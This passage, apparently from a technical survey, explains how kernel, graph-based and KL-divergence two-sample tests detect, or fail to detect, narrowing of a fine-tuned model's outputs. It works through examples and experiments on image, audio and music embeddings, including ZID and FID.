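(At this bandwidth the exact values and the standard deviation are all about 40% smaller, so the multiples hardly change.) The contraction is easy to detect because it lowers the total variance. The change in the last row is far more drastic, since the tuned model no longer varies along 384 coordinates, but it leaves the total variance the same. The test would usually miss this change with 100 responses from each model and detect it with 1,000, because the standard deviation would be ten times smaller.

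Reducing σ gives more weight to the later terms, which is why the narrower kernel did so much better in the simulation with 500 points. But if σ is too small, the test loses power even against a shift in the mean.

Image researchers often use the cubic kernel, (1 + x·y/d)³, where d is the number of dimensions and x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Writing u for x·y/d, the kernel multiplies out to 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The constants cancel again. Averaging x·y over independent embeddings gives the product of their means, so the 3u terms combine to (3/d)‖μ_P − μ_Q‖². Similarly, (x·y)² and (x·y)³ compare averages of products of two and three coordinates. The result is exact:

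MMD² = (3/d)‖ΔM₁‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

ΔM₁ is the difference in means, ΔM₂ the difference in second moments (the average products of pairs of coordinates) and ΔM₃ the difference in third moments. A difference in covariance alone makes ΔM₂ nonzero, so MMD² is positive. The ΔM₂ term has an extra factor of 1/d, but Radzikowski and Modrzejewski caution that power also depends on the size of the moments and the chance variation in all three terms, not just on the coefficients.

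Unlike the Gaussian kernel, the cubic kernel cannot detect some differences at all. Suppose a one-dimensional feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the reference model. In the tuned model, it is 0 with probability 1/2 and −√2 or √2 with probability 1/4 each. The feature never takes the same value in both models, but its first three moments are identical, so the cubic MMD is zero.

### How dimension changes power

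Gretton and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the MMD estimate that does not depend on the dimension of the data. Reddi and colleagues argue that people have wrongly inferred that the test's power does not depend on dimension either. The MMD itself can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, even though the error may stay small.

Simulations can hide the loss of power in high dimensions if the tuned mean differs by 1 in every coordinate, because each added dimension then brings more evidence. Reddi and colleagues instead held constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. In one experiment, the means of two normal distributions differed by one standard deviation in a single coordinate, and all the other coordinates had the same distribution. Power fell as they added dimensions, whichever bandwidth they used. When the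 bandwidth σ is √d standard deviations, where d is the number of dimensions, MMD² is roughly 1/(e(d + 2)), which is about 0.03 for 10 dimensions and 0.004 for 100. If the distributions differ instead in the variance of one coordinate, MMD² falls even faster, in proportion to 1/d².

In high dimensions, the distances between random points are also nearly equal. Over such a short range, the curve of a Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line, and a kernel that was exactly linear in D² would detect only differences in means. The curvature matters when the average distance differs between the two samples, as it does when their total variances differ. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out how the detectable differences depend on N, the total number of observations. If N grows more slowly than √d, energy distance and MMD with common kernels detect differences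 in means and total variances. If N grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^(3/2), they also detect differences in the rest of the covariance matrix. Detecting differences in higher moments requires still faster growth. For 768 dimensions, √d is about 28 and d^(3/2) is about 21,000, but these are not cut-offs, because growth rates leave out constant factors.

In *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Zhu and Shao (2019) reached a similar conclusion for permutation tests whose sample size stays fixed or grows slowly as the dimension increases. In one simulation, they compared samples of 70 and 30 points in 500 dimensions. Energy distance and MMD detected small shifts in the mean about as well as a competing test, but had very little power against a 5% difference in scale, which two other tests detected reliably. Chen also found that energy distance and MMD lost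 power as the dimension grew and the difference in scale shrank, partly because opposite changes within the two samples can cancel.

Zhu and Shao also tried the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Tests based on it can detect any difference in the distribution of single coordinates. In a comparison of normal coordinates with coordinates that were −1 or 1 with equal probability, the means and variances matched, and only the L1 test had power. However, none of the tests has reliable power in high dimensions if the two samples differ only in how their coordinates relate to each other.

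Both analyses assume limited dependence between coordinates. Yan and Zhang, for example, require the variance along every direction to stay bounded as dimensions are added. Embeddings of real text may violate this condition, so the theory indicates which changes are likely to be hard to detect, but the actual power can only be measured on real embeddings.

### What token kernels can miss

The Hamming kernel has a similar weakness. Its MMD² sums the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. Two models that never write the same sentence can therefore have an MMD² of zero, as in the earlier example of the king and the queen, and the test then can't detect the difference however many responses are sampled.

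The exact-match kernel can distinguish any two distributions in principle, but only if the samples contain repeats. Consider a reference model that writes 50 tokens and picks A or B at random for each, which gives 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) equally likely responses. Fine-tuning could narrow it in several ways:

- The fixed-ending model always writes A for the last ten tokens.
- The copied-ending model repeats its first ten tokens as its last ten.
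- The two-response model writes either 50 As or 50 Bs, each half the time.

| Tuned model | Possible responses | Hamming MMD² | Expected matching pairs in 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-ending | 2⁴⁰ | 5 | 0.000000005 |
| Copied-ending | 2⁴⁰ | 0 | 0.000000005 |
| Two-response | 2 | 0 | 2,475 |

The Hamming test easily detects the fixed ending, because A has become more common at ten positions. It cannot detect the two-response model, even though that model has collapsed almost completely, because A and B are still equally common at every position. Real fine-tuning usually changes some token frequencies as well, so narrowing will rarely be this hard to detect.

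The exact-match test detects the two-response model immediately. The other two models have a range about a thousand times smaller than the reference model's, but the analyst would still need about 1.5 million tuned responses to expect one repeat.

Neither test detects the copied ending with samples of ordinary size. But an analyst who thought to check whether the last ten tokens repeat the first ten would need only a handful of responses, because they do so in every response from the tuned model and in only one in 1,024 from the reference model.

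## Why a distance cannot show that one distribution lies inside another

Even when a test correctly detects a change in the tuned model's output distribution, the size of the distance does not show what kind of change it was. With the exact-match kernel, MMD² is 0.1 for both the five-name model and the replacement model. The three averages that make up MMD² explain why the two values are equal.

### Equal distances for different changes

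An answer from the five-name model matches one from the reference model with probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1, so MMD² is 0.1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. For the replacement model, the probability of a match is 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05, so MMD² is also 0.1 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The table also includes a case of widening, in which the reference model gives five names and the tuned model gives ten.

| Reference model | Tuned model | Within reference | Within tuned | Between | MMD² | Total variation |
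|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names | Five of them | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ten names | Five of them and five new | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Five names | All of them and five new | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Total variation is half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of responses. It is 0.5 in every row.

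Every distance has the same value when the two distributions swap places. Containment is different, because if the tuned model's support lies inside the reference model's and is smaller, the reverse cannot also be true. A narrowing therefore produces the same distance as the widening that would undo it. A distance can at most rule containment out, as a total variation of 1 does, because the models then share no responses. Chen (2026) raises the same objection in *What FID Hides* to Fréchet Inception Distance and Kernel Inception Distance, two common scores for image generators that do not change when the real and generated images swap places.

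An analyst can tell the cases apart by examining the three averages separately. Average similarity within the tuned sample is higher than within the reference sample for the narrowing, equal for the replacement and lower for the widening. The between-sample average also separates the five-name model from the replacement model. Each reference name has probability 0.1, so this average is 0.1 times the share of tuned answers that use one of those names.

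### How opposite changes cancel

Adding the averages together can also hide a change altogether. Write s_P and s_Q for the average similarities within the reference and tuned samples, and s_PQ for the average between them. Shuffling the labels does not alter s̄, the average similarity over all pairs in the pooled sample. Once s_P and s_Q are known, s_PQ can therefore take only one value. Substituting that value into the formula for MMD² gives, for n responses from each model,

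MMD² = (2 − 1/n) × [(s_P − s̄) + (s_Q − s̄)]

MMD² is about twice the sum of two deviations, so deviations with opposite signs partly offset each other. The five-name model has an s̄ of 0.125 and deviations of −0.025 and +0.075. Both deviations are +0.025 for the replacement model, so the sum is 0.05 for each model.

In high dimensions the cancellation can be almost complete. With the 768 independent normal coordinates used earlier, and every tuned response moved 10% closer to the mean, nearly all pairs of reference responses are about 39 apart, pairs of tuned responses about 35, and mixed pairs about 37. With σ² = 1,536, the Gaussian kernel turns these distances into average similarities of 0.607, 0.667 and 0.636. The reference responses are more similar to the tuned responses than to each other, so s_P falls below the pooled average by about as much as s_Q rises above it.

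MMD² is only 0.0014, but the gap between s_P and s_Q is 0.060. If both samples of 100 came from the reference model, that gap would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The contraction moves the gap by more than 25 standard deviations, but moves MMD² by only about 4 of its own.

Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, showed how this affects power. They drew 50 points from each of two normal distributions in 50 dimensions and applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel. The test rejected in 91% of runs when only the means differed. When they also made one variance 4% larger, the rate fell to 89%, even though the distributions now differed in two ways. With equal means and a 10% difference in variance, the test rejected in 7% of runs, barely above the 5% level.

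The same thing happened with real data. Song and Chen compared daily maps of where taxis from New York's JFK airport dropped passengers off in January and February 2015. The average similarity within January was 0.061 lower than the average between the months, while the average within February was 0.070 higher. MMD² was the sum of these two differences, 0.009, with a p-value of 0.141. A test that kept the averages separate gave a p-value of 0.031.

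### Testing the sum and the difference

Graph tests are subject to the same cancellation. *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (Chen and Friedman, 2013) proposes a remedy and illustrates the problem with two samples of 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, where the second sample has a slightly different mean and a standard deviation 10% larger. The minimum spanning tree had 979 links between the samples, close to the roughly 1,000 expected under random labelling, so the Friedman–Rafsky test did not detect the difference. But 991 links lay within the first sample and only 29 within the second, compared with about 500 expected for each.

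This happens because a high-dimensional space has so much room. The more spread-out sample forms an outer shell around the other. Chen and Friedman estimated that the surface of a ball of radius 1 can hold about 10¹⁰ points in 30 dimensions, and about 10²⁰ in 65, if no two are closer together than 1. A sample of ordinary size leaves the shell almost empty, so most outer points have an inner point as their nearest neighbour and link to it. This does not happen in one dimension. In the earlier example of eight response lengths, the tree had two links within the reference sample and three within the tuned sample, both above the expected 1.5.

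The generalized edge-count test uses the same tree (or a denser graph) but keeps the two within-sample counts apart:

1. Count the links within the reference sample, R_P, and within the tuned sample, R_Q.
2. Subtract the averages that shuffling would give, μ_P and μ_Q.
3. Combine the deviations, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the two counts under shuffling:

S = (R_P − μ_P, R_Q − μ_Q) Σ⁻¹ (R_P − μ_P, R_Q − μ_Q)ᵀ

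S is large if either count is unusual, whatever the direction. It also splits into two parts. When the samples are the same size, R_P and R_Q have the same variance under shuffling. The covariance of R_P + R_Q with R_P − R_Q is the difference between those variances, which is zero. S has the same value whichever pair of coordinates describes the counts, so

S = Z_sum² + Z_diff²

where Z_sum and Z_diff are the sum and the difference, each measured in standard deviations from its average under shuffling. The Friedman–Rafsky test uses only Z_sum, because the number of links between the samples is the total number of links minus R_P + R_Q. According to *Graph-based Change Point Detection for Functional Data* (2025), the sum responds particularly to shifts in location and the difference to changes in scale.

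For samples of sizes m and n, the sum becomes R_P/(m − 1) + R_Q/(n − 1). Chu and Chen (2017), in *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Change-Point Detection for Multivariate and non-Euclidean Data*, explain that links are less likely to form within the smaller sample. They also show that the older count detects shifts less often when the sizes are unequal. In sequences whose mean shifted after the first 250 observations, it detected the shift in 97 of 100 runs when 250 observations followed, but in only 83 when 500 did.

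Song and Chen's generalized kernel test applies the same formula to s_P and s_Q. With shuffled p-values, its sum part is equivalent to the ordinary MMD test, so the difference part is what the new test adds. If the reference and tuned samples swap places, S stays the same and Z_diff changes sign. When the difference is the reference value minus the tuned value, a negative sign means that the tuned responses are more alike. (Chen builds on both parts in a diagnostic for generative models called ZID.)

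Adding the difference slightly reduces the test's power to detect pure shifts in the mean. With 50 points per sample and the densest of their graphs, Chen and Friedman's test detected such a shift in 100 dimensions in 82 of 100 runs, while the older count detected it in 90. When the samples differed only in scale, by 15% in 20 dimensions, Chen and Friedman's test detected the change in 80 runs and the older count in 18.

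Some comparisons exaggerate the benefit. In 1,000 dimensions, Song and Chen's test detected a 4% difference in variance in 91% of runs, while the standard MMD test never rejected. Part of this gap arose because the MMD test's threshold, which was set by a bootstrap (a form of resampling), was too strict. The test also never rejected when the distributions were identical, although it should have done so 5% of the time.

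In *Cursive*, Chen removed this problem by using the same 199 shuffles for every test. The simulation drew 100 points from each of two normal distributions with equal means in up to 30,000 dimensions. Their standard deviations differed by a factor of 1 + 1/√d in d dimensions, or 10% for 100 dimensions and less than 0.6% for 30,000. The power of S stayed close to 100% throughout, while the older edge count, energy distance and MMD all lost a substantial part of their power.

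In this simulation, the difference in scale shrinks as the dimension d grows, but it remains just as detectable from the squared lengths of the points. The expected squared length of a point differs between the samples by about 2√d, and its standard deviation is about 1.8√d, so the ratio is the same in any dimension. The other tests lose this information. MMD² does so because it depends on the square of the difference in total variance, which shrinks relative to its own chance variation.

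### Narrower does not mean contained

Z_diff distinguishes narrowing from widening, but it cannot show whether the original model also gave the tuned model's responses. Suppose a tuned model gives five new names, each with probability 0.2. Its collision probability is 0.2, the same as the five-name model's, so the difference is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for both.

The between-sample average separates these two models, since it is 0.1 for the old names and 0 for the new ones. It can do so because every reference name is equally likely. With unequal probabilities, even the three averages together are not enough:

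| Name | Reference model | Contained model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clara | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| David | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Elena | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For both tuned models, the average is 0.28 within the reference sample, 0.5 within the tuned sample and 0.2 between them, so MMD² is 0.38. Total variation is also the same, at 0.6. But the contained model gives only names that the reference model also gives, while half of the mixed model's answers are a name the reference model never gives. The distances still match because the mixed model also favours Anna, the reference model's most common name. An analyst would see the difference immediately by looking at the names.

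The sign also depends on the kernel. Suppose the reference model generates ten different love stories equally often, and the tuned model generates one love story and one war story, each half the time. Under the exact-match kernel, average similarity within a model rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which indicates narrowing. A kernel that compares only the topic gives an average of 1 for the reference model and 0.5 for the tuned model, which indicates widening. Both are correct because the tuned model produces fewer distinct stories but covers more topics.

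### Support when every string is possible

The zero probabilities in these examples are a simplification. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax function, which converts a language model's scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. If "support" meant everything with a probability above zero, the reference and tuned models would have the same support, and no fine-tuning could produce the subset relation. Truncated sampling creates zeros, but the support then depends on the truncation setting as well as the model.

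With a minimum probability, the analyst can measure two quantities:

- The new share is the tuned model's total probability for responses that are in its support but not in the reference model's.
- The lost share is the reference model's total probability for responses that are in its support but not in the tuned model's.

The subset relation holds when the new share is zero and the lost share is not. (The precision and recall scores used for image generators estimate closely related quantities.)

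Wu and colleagues apply a threshold to questions instead of responses. They count a question as accessible to a model if its chance of answering correctly exceeds the threshold. In practice, they count it if at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. They then compare a model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers. In one comparison, each version solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. In another, covering 3,404 questions, the model lost 175 and gained 48 after training. The trained model solved fewer questions, but because of the 48 gains, the new set did not lie inside the old one. Some gains and losses would also appear between two sets of attempts by the same model, because a question it rarely answers correctly may be solved in one set and not in the other.

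That problem affects names too. If the threshold is 0.01, a name with exactly that probability is missing from 100 answers 37% of the time. The analyst needs 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A claim that a tuned response is new therefore requires a large sample from the reference model, however often the response appears in the tuned sample.

The choice of threshold can even reverse the result. Suppose the reference model gives 200 names with probability 0.005 each, and the tuned model keeps 20 of them at 0.05 each. With a threshold of 0.01, the reference model's support is empty and the tuned model's contains 20 names, so a severe narrowing looks like an expansion. The threshold has to lie below the probabilities of the reference model's ordinary responses, which requires either collecting more samples or grouping the responses into broader kinds. Names close to the threshold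 also need care, because a small fall in probability, such as from 0.011 to 0.009, removes a name from the support.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because its value depends on the order of the distributions:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL(Q‖P) averages over the tuned model's responses and is infinite if the tuned model gives a response that the reference model never gives. KL(P‖Q) averages over the reference model's responses and is infinite if the tuned model never gives one of them. For the five-name model, KL(Q‖P) is 5 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2, or about 0.69, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

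| Reference model | Tuned model | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) | New share | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names | Five of them | ln 2 | Infinite | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ten names | Five of them and five new | Infinite | Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five names | All of them and five new | Infinite | ln 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ten names | Five new names | Infinite | Infinite | 1 | 1 |

If the list of names is finite and probabilities can be exactly zero, a finite KL(Q‖P) and an infinite KL(P‖Q) together show that Q's names are a strict subset of P's. Real language models give no name a probability of exactly zero, so both values are finite and this test no longer works. If the five-name model gave each lost name a probability of 0.0001, KL(P‖Q) would be about 3.1, and at 0.000001 it would be about 5.4. A sample of 100 answers would rarely distinguish these two models, because even the first would produce a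 lost name in only about 5% of such samples.

A KL(Q‖P) of ln 2 also does not prove that the tuned model has only kept old responses. A tuned model would have a KL(Q‖P) of about 0.69, which is ln 2, if it drew about one answer in six from a group of responses that together make up 0.1% of the reference model's output and left the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged.

The direction also matters during training, because a penalty based on KL(Q‖P) discourages adding new responses much more strongly than dropping old ones. The reinforcement learning objective that Wu and colleagues give has an optional penalty, the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. Its average over the tuned model's responses is KL(Q‖P). If a model keeps only responses that had a total probability of c and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/c). It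 is therefore 0.69 when the model drops half of the reference model's output and 2.3 when it keeps only one of the ten names. KL(Q‖P) would be 6.2 if the model moved half of its answers to responses that had a total probability of one in a million.

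## Experiments with planted changes in image, audio and music samples

Theory shows which changes should be hard to detect, but to measure a test's power on real data, someone has to create a difference of known kind and size. Two studies from 2026 did so with embeddings of images, audio and music. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski examined the kernels that developers already use to score generators, while Chen, in *What FID Hides*, proposed a new test and compared it with older ones. Neither study used text. Both followed the same basic procedure:

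1. Draw two separate samples of embeddings from the same collection of real items.
2. Change one sample in a known way, for example by moving every point 10% closer to the mean.
3. Run a permutation test at the 5% level.
4. Repeat with fresh draws and count the rejections.
5. Do the same without step 2, to check the level.

Some of these findings apply to text, because the tests work on vectors regardless of what the vectors represent. A kernel that responds mainly to differences in means will do so for stories as well as photographs. The rejection rates don't carry over, because they depend on how the embeddings are spread out. Even within these experiments, one narrow Gaussian kernel detected a certain rotation of the data in every music and audio run, but in only 26 of 50 photograph runs. The planted-change data also have no prompts. A sample of 780 photographs covers one broad collection,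 whereas a language model evaluation might have 20 answers to each of 40 prompts.

### Contraction and mode drop at 780 items per sample

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used five sets of embeddings with 128 to 2,048 dimensions: one of folk tunes, two of the same audio clips, and two of photographs (the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 collections). Each sample had 780 items. Most results come from 20 runs, so even a test that rejected in all 20 might have a true power of only about 84%. The audio runs also overlap, since each used 1,560 of only 1,999 clips.

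The kernels come from two published scores. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is MMD with the cubic kernel, and developers usually compute it on embeddings from Inception, an image-recognition network. Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) is MMD with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance. An older score, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), fits a normal distribution to each sample and compares the two fits:

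FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_PΣ_Q)^½)

Here tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so tr Σ is the total variance V.

To compare different kinds of change fairly, the experiments match them by how far the points move. A mean shift of strength s moves every point by s√V. A contraction moves each point by s times its distance from the mean, and the root-mean-square of these movements is also s√V. At s = 0.1 the two changes are therefore equally large in this sense, but not necessarily equally easy to detect. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each test rejected, as a range across the sets of embeddings. The narrow kernel is a Gaussian with σ² equal to 0.05 times the median squared distance.

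| Planted change | Median Gaussian | Cubic | Narrow Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift, s = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 90–100 |
| Contraction, s = 0.1 | 100 | 0–30 | 100 |
| Contraction within clusters, s = 0.1 | 95–100 | 0–10 | 100 |
| Half of the largest cluster removed, mean restored (music and audio only) | 5–8 | 0–6 | 10–68 |
| Half of the least-displacing cluster removed | 0–14 | 0–14 | 0–14 |

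The median-bandwidth kernel detected the contraction in every run, while the cubic kernel detected it in at most 6 of 20. The contraction also moved the KAD score by 6 to 20 standard deviations of its ordinary variation, but the KID score by at most about one. As the expansions of the two kernels suggest, the Gaussian kernel responds to total variance as well as to the mean, while the cubic kernel responds mainly to the mean at this sample size.

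Fine-tuning might also narrow outputs in just one respect, such as by making every story equally cheerful. In three of the sets, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski reduced variation by 30% along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. The median kernel rejected in 66% to 100% of runs and the cubic kernel in 10%. But when they instead increased the variation of the music embeddings by 30% along a random direction, no test rejected in more than 2 of 20 runs. Even a proportionally large change in a minor feature of the outputs can barely alter the distances between embeddings.

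The loss of a kind of item was harder to detect. If a share ε of the points disappears, the mean of the rest moves by εD/(1 − ε), where D is the distance from the overall mean to the centre of the missing points. Removing half of the largest of ten clusters moved the mean by about 4% to 6% of √V, and tests with the median and cubic kernels detected the loss because of this shift. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski subtracted the shift, both tests rejected the null hypothesis about as rarely as they did for unchanged samples.

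A cluster near the centre has a small D, so removing it hardly moves the mean. They therefore also removed half of whichever cluster displaced the mean least. None of the four kernel procedures rejected in more than 14% of runs, even though one of them, MMDAgg, combines many kernels. A permutation test of the Fréchet distance rejected in at most 4 of 20 runs. Tests like these could easily miss fine-tuning that halved the frequency of a fairly typical kind of response.

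In the mode-drop experiment, the experimenters had to refill the sample after deleting points, and at first they did so by copying some of the remaining points. The copies made up 8% to 10% of the sample. The narrow kernel and MMDAgg rejected in every run with copies, even when no cluster had lost any points, while the median kernel rejected in at most 12% of such runs. The experimenters had to remove the copies because these rejections would have looked like detections of a mode drop. But a language model that repeats itself does produce near-identical outputs, so a narrow kernel's sensitivity to them is useful for detecting repetition.

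### Recall can fall when no kind of item is missing

Four common scores for generators, precision, recall, density and coverage, seem better suited to detecting lost kinds because they count neighbours instead of averaging similarities. They use balls centred on sample points, each with a radius equal to the distance from its centre to that point's k-th nearest neighbour in the same sample. Precision is the share of generated points inside at least one reference ball, and recall is the share of reference points inside at least one generated ball. Density is the average number of reference balls that contain a generated point, divided by k. Coverage is the share of reference balls that contain at least one generated point.

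Radzikowski and Modrzejewski computed all four scores on the same planted changes, with k = 5. Removing half a cluster changed none of the scores by more than 0.05, whether they restored the mean or chose the cluster whose removal caused the least displacement. Contraction within clusters had a much larger effect. With Inception embeddings, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.13 and density rose to 10.1.

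Recall fell sharply when the samples were contracted, even though every kind of item was still present, and hardly changed when half of one cluster was removed. Contraction shrinks the balls around the generated points and pulls them inwards, which leaves the outlying reference points outside. When half of a cluster is removed, the remaining points still have balls around them, and these grow because the points are further apart. Recall measures which regions the sample reaches, so halving the frequency of one kind of item need not lower it. An analyst who sees low recall in a tuned model should read some of the responses before concluding that whole kinds of response have disappeared.

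### What a lower temperature does

The planted changes are artificial, and Radzikowski and Modrzejewski warn that they do not model any particular failure of a generator. For a more natural case of narrowing, they also sampled a small GPT-2-style transformer, which writes music token by token, at several temperatures. They report the range of outputs and the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct items calculated from pairwise similarities, each as a percentage of its value for the training tunes.

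| Temperature | Total variance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 95 | 83 |
| 0.85 | 102 | 90 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 99 |
| 1.2 | 121 | 115 |

At temperature 0.5 many outputs got stuck in loops, and the software could not convert them into usable music, so the real loss of range was probably greater. All four kernel procedures distinguished temperature 0.7 from 1.0, and 0.85 from 1.0, in every run.

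The tests may have picked up something other than narrowing, although this result looks more encouraging than those for the planted mode drops. In both comparisons, the difference in means accounted for about 73% of the Fréchet distance. Lowering the temperature changed the typical tune as well as making the tunes more alike, and a shift in the mean is easy to detect. Fine-tuning that changes a model's style could cause a rejection in the same way. Total variance would not settle whether the range has shrunk, since it was slightly higher at temperature 0.85 than at 1.0, while the Vendi score was lower.

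### ZID and its signed reading

Chen's test, called ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic), was designed to detect many kinds of change and to report a direction where it can. It starts from three measures of similarity:

- a nearest-neighbour graph in which closer neighbours count for more;
- a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth;
- a Gaussian kernel with 0.175 times that bandwidth, which responds to unusually close pairs.

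For each measure, ZID keeps the sum and the difference of the two within-sample similarities as separate components, giving six in total. A version of the Simes rule combines them into one score, which is large if any one component is very large. A permutation test of this score gives the p-value.

ZID determines the direction from the three difference components alone. It combines their sizes into a second score and computes that score's p-value by shuffling. If the p-value is above 0.05, ZID gives no direction. Otherwise, it considers the components more than about two standard deviations from zero. If all of these are negative, ZID reports "under-dispersion", meaning the generated items are more alike than the reference items. If all are positive, it reports "over-dispersion". If the signs disagree, it reports a conflict.

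A conflict between results at two bandwidths can be informative. In one experiment, Chen optimized 512 images of visual noise to have the same mean and covariance as real photographs in the Inception embedding. The difference component was −3.5 with the median bandwidth and +4.3 with the narrow one. The noise images were more alike than the photographs on a broad scale but had fewer very close pairs. A tuned language model could show a similar pattern if it wrote about fewer subjects but repeated itself less within each one.

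### Different tests catch contraction and missing classes

Chen's comparison most directly relevant to narrowing used samples of 200 CIFAR-10 photographs, with Inception embeddings reduced to 128 dimensions. One planted change moved every point 5% closer to the mean, which Chen calls "collapse", although it is a very mild contraction. The other removed two of the ten classes of photograph. Each row of the table shows the share of 300 runs in which a test based on the named score rejected the null hypothesis.

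| Test | 5% contraction | Two of ten classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| ZID | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| FID | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| KID | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Density | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Classifier | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Only ZID did well in both columns of the table. FID and KID detected the missing classes, probably through the change in the mean, but almost never detected the contraction. Density detected the contraction, because generated points then lie inside more of the reference balls, but rarely detected the missing classes, because the remaining photographs are as close to real ones as before. The classifier had only 100 photographs from each sample to train on, and to detect the contraction it would have had to learn a shell-shaped boundary between two clouds of points around the same centre.

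FID's failure on contraction follows from its formula. Because of sampling error, FID is not zero even when both samples come from the same source. Call this baseline F. If one sample then contracts to c times its original spread, the score becomes approximately

FID(c) ≈ cF + (1 − c)²V

A slight contraction lowers the first term while the second is still tiny, so the score improves. Chen observed this with 2,500 photographs per sample and all 2,048 dimensions, where FID was 19.50 for the unchanged sample and 19.43 after a 10% contraction. When Chen compared 100 pairs of mild and severe contractions, FID gave the severe contraction the worse score in only 27 pairs, while ZID did so in all 100.

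Coverage detected the missing classes here, even though it had barely moved in Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's mode drops. Losing two whole classes removed a fifth of the photographs and left nothing of either class, whereas losing half of one cluster removed only about a tenth of the sample. Coverage also did poorly when there were many classes. With Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the coverage test rejected in only 33% of runs after Chen removed 100 of them, compared with 94% for FID and 80% for ZID. A sample of 200 photographs has on average one per class, so the balls around the reference points must extend across several classes. Open-ended prompts may pose the same problem because they allow many kinds of answer.

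Chen ran an ablation of ZID and found that its sensitivity to spread comes from the three difference components. When only the spread changed, these components alone had a power of 0.837, while the three sum components alone had 0.073, barely above the 5% level. For a shift in location, the sum components had a power of 0.850 and the difference components 0.063. The full test had a power of 0.750 for the change in spread, so an analyst interested only in spread loses some power by using it. The ablation did not include missing classes. If missing classes mainly affect the mean, as the results for KID suggest, the sum components should matter more for detecting them.

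PERMDISP, a much simpler test, also beat ZID at detecting changes in spread, with a power of 0.87 in Chen's main experiment. It compares the average distance of each sample's points from that sample's centre. But ZID detected a wider range of changes, with a power of at least 0.70 for all eight kinds in that experiment, while each of the twelve outside tests had a power of 0.08 or lower for at least one.

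Power for one kind of change cannot be compared with power for another, because Chen chose how strong each change would be. For the eight-way comparison, Chen used pilot runs to choose strengths at which the best test had high power but did not always reject. The assessment of ZID is also not independent, because Chen created it, using components from earlier work with colleagues. The finding that KID is weak at detecting contraction has better support, because Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found the same thing independently with other data.

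Another of Chen's experiments used sample sizes closer to those a language-model evaluation might have for each prompt. It applied the same 5% contraction to normally distributed vectors in 100 dimensions. A test that kept the sum and difference separate, using only the median-bandwidth kernel, had a power of 0.50 with 20 points per sample, 0.66 with 30 and 0.99 with 100. KID's power was only 0.08 even with 1,000. Embeddings of answers to a single prompt probably vary in far fewer than 100 independent directions, which would make the contraction harder to detect. In 10 dimensions, the same test needed 100 points per sample to detect a 10% contraction in 84% of runs.

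### Guidance and truncation in image generators

Chen also applied ZID to image generators with a setting that trades variety for quality. In DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, classifier-free guidance controls how strongly the model steers each image towards the requested class. High guidance produces clean but similar images. Chen generated 500 images for each of six classes at four settings and compared them with real photographs of the same class, much as an analyst would compare answers to one prompt at a time. These are the results for one class:

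| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | Signed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 | +41 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 0.64 | −50 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −100 |
| 8 | 38.4 | 0.70 | 0.07 | −148 |

FID is almost the same at guidance 1 and guidance 8, but the images are more varied than the photographs at guidance 1 and much less varied at guidance 8. The signed reading changed from positive to negative as guidance increased in all six classes. In this class it was already negative at guidance 2, which had the best FID, so the generator with the best score had narrowed too. A second model, SiT-XL/2, was over-dispersed at guidance 1 and under-dispersed from guidance 4 upwards in every class.

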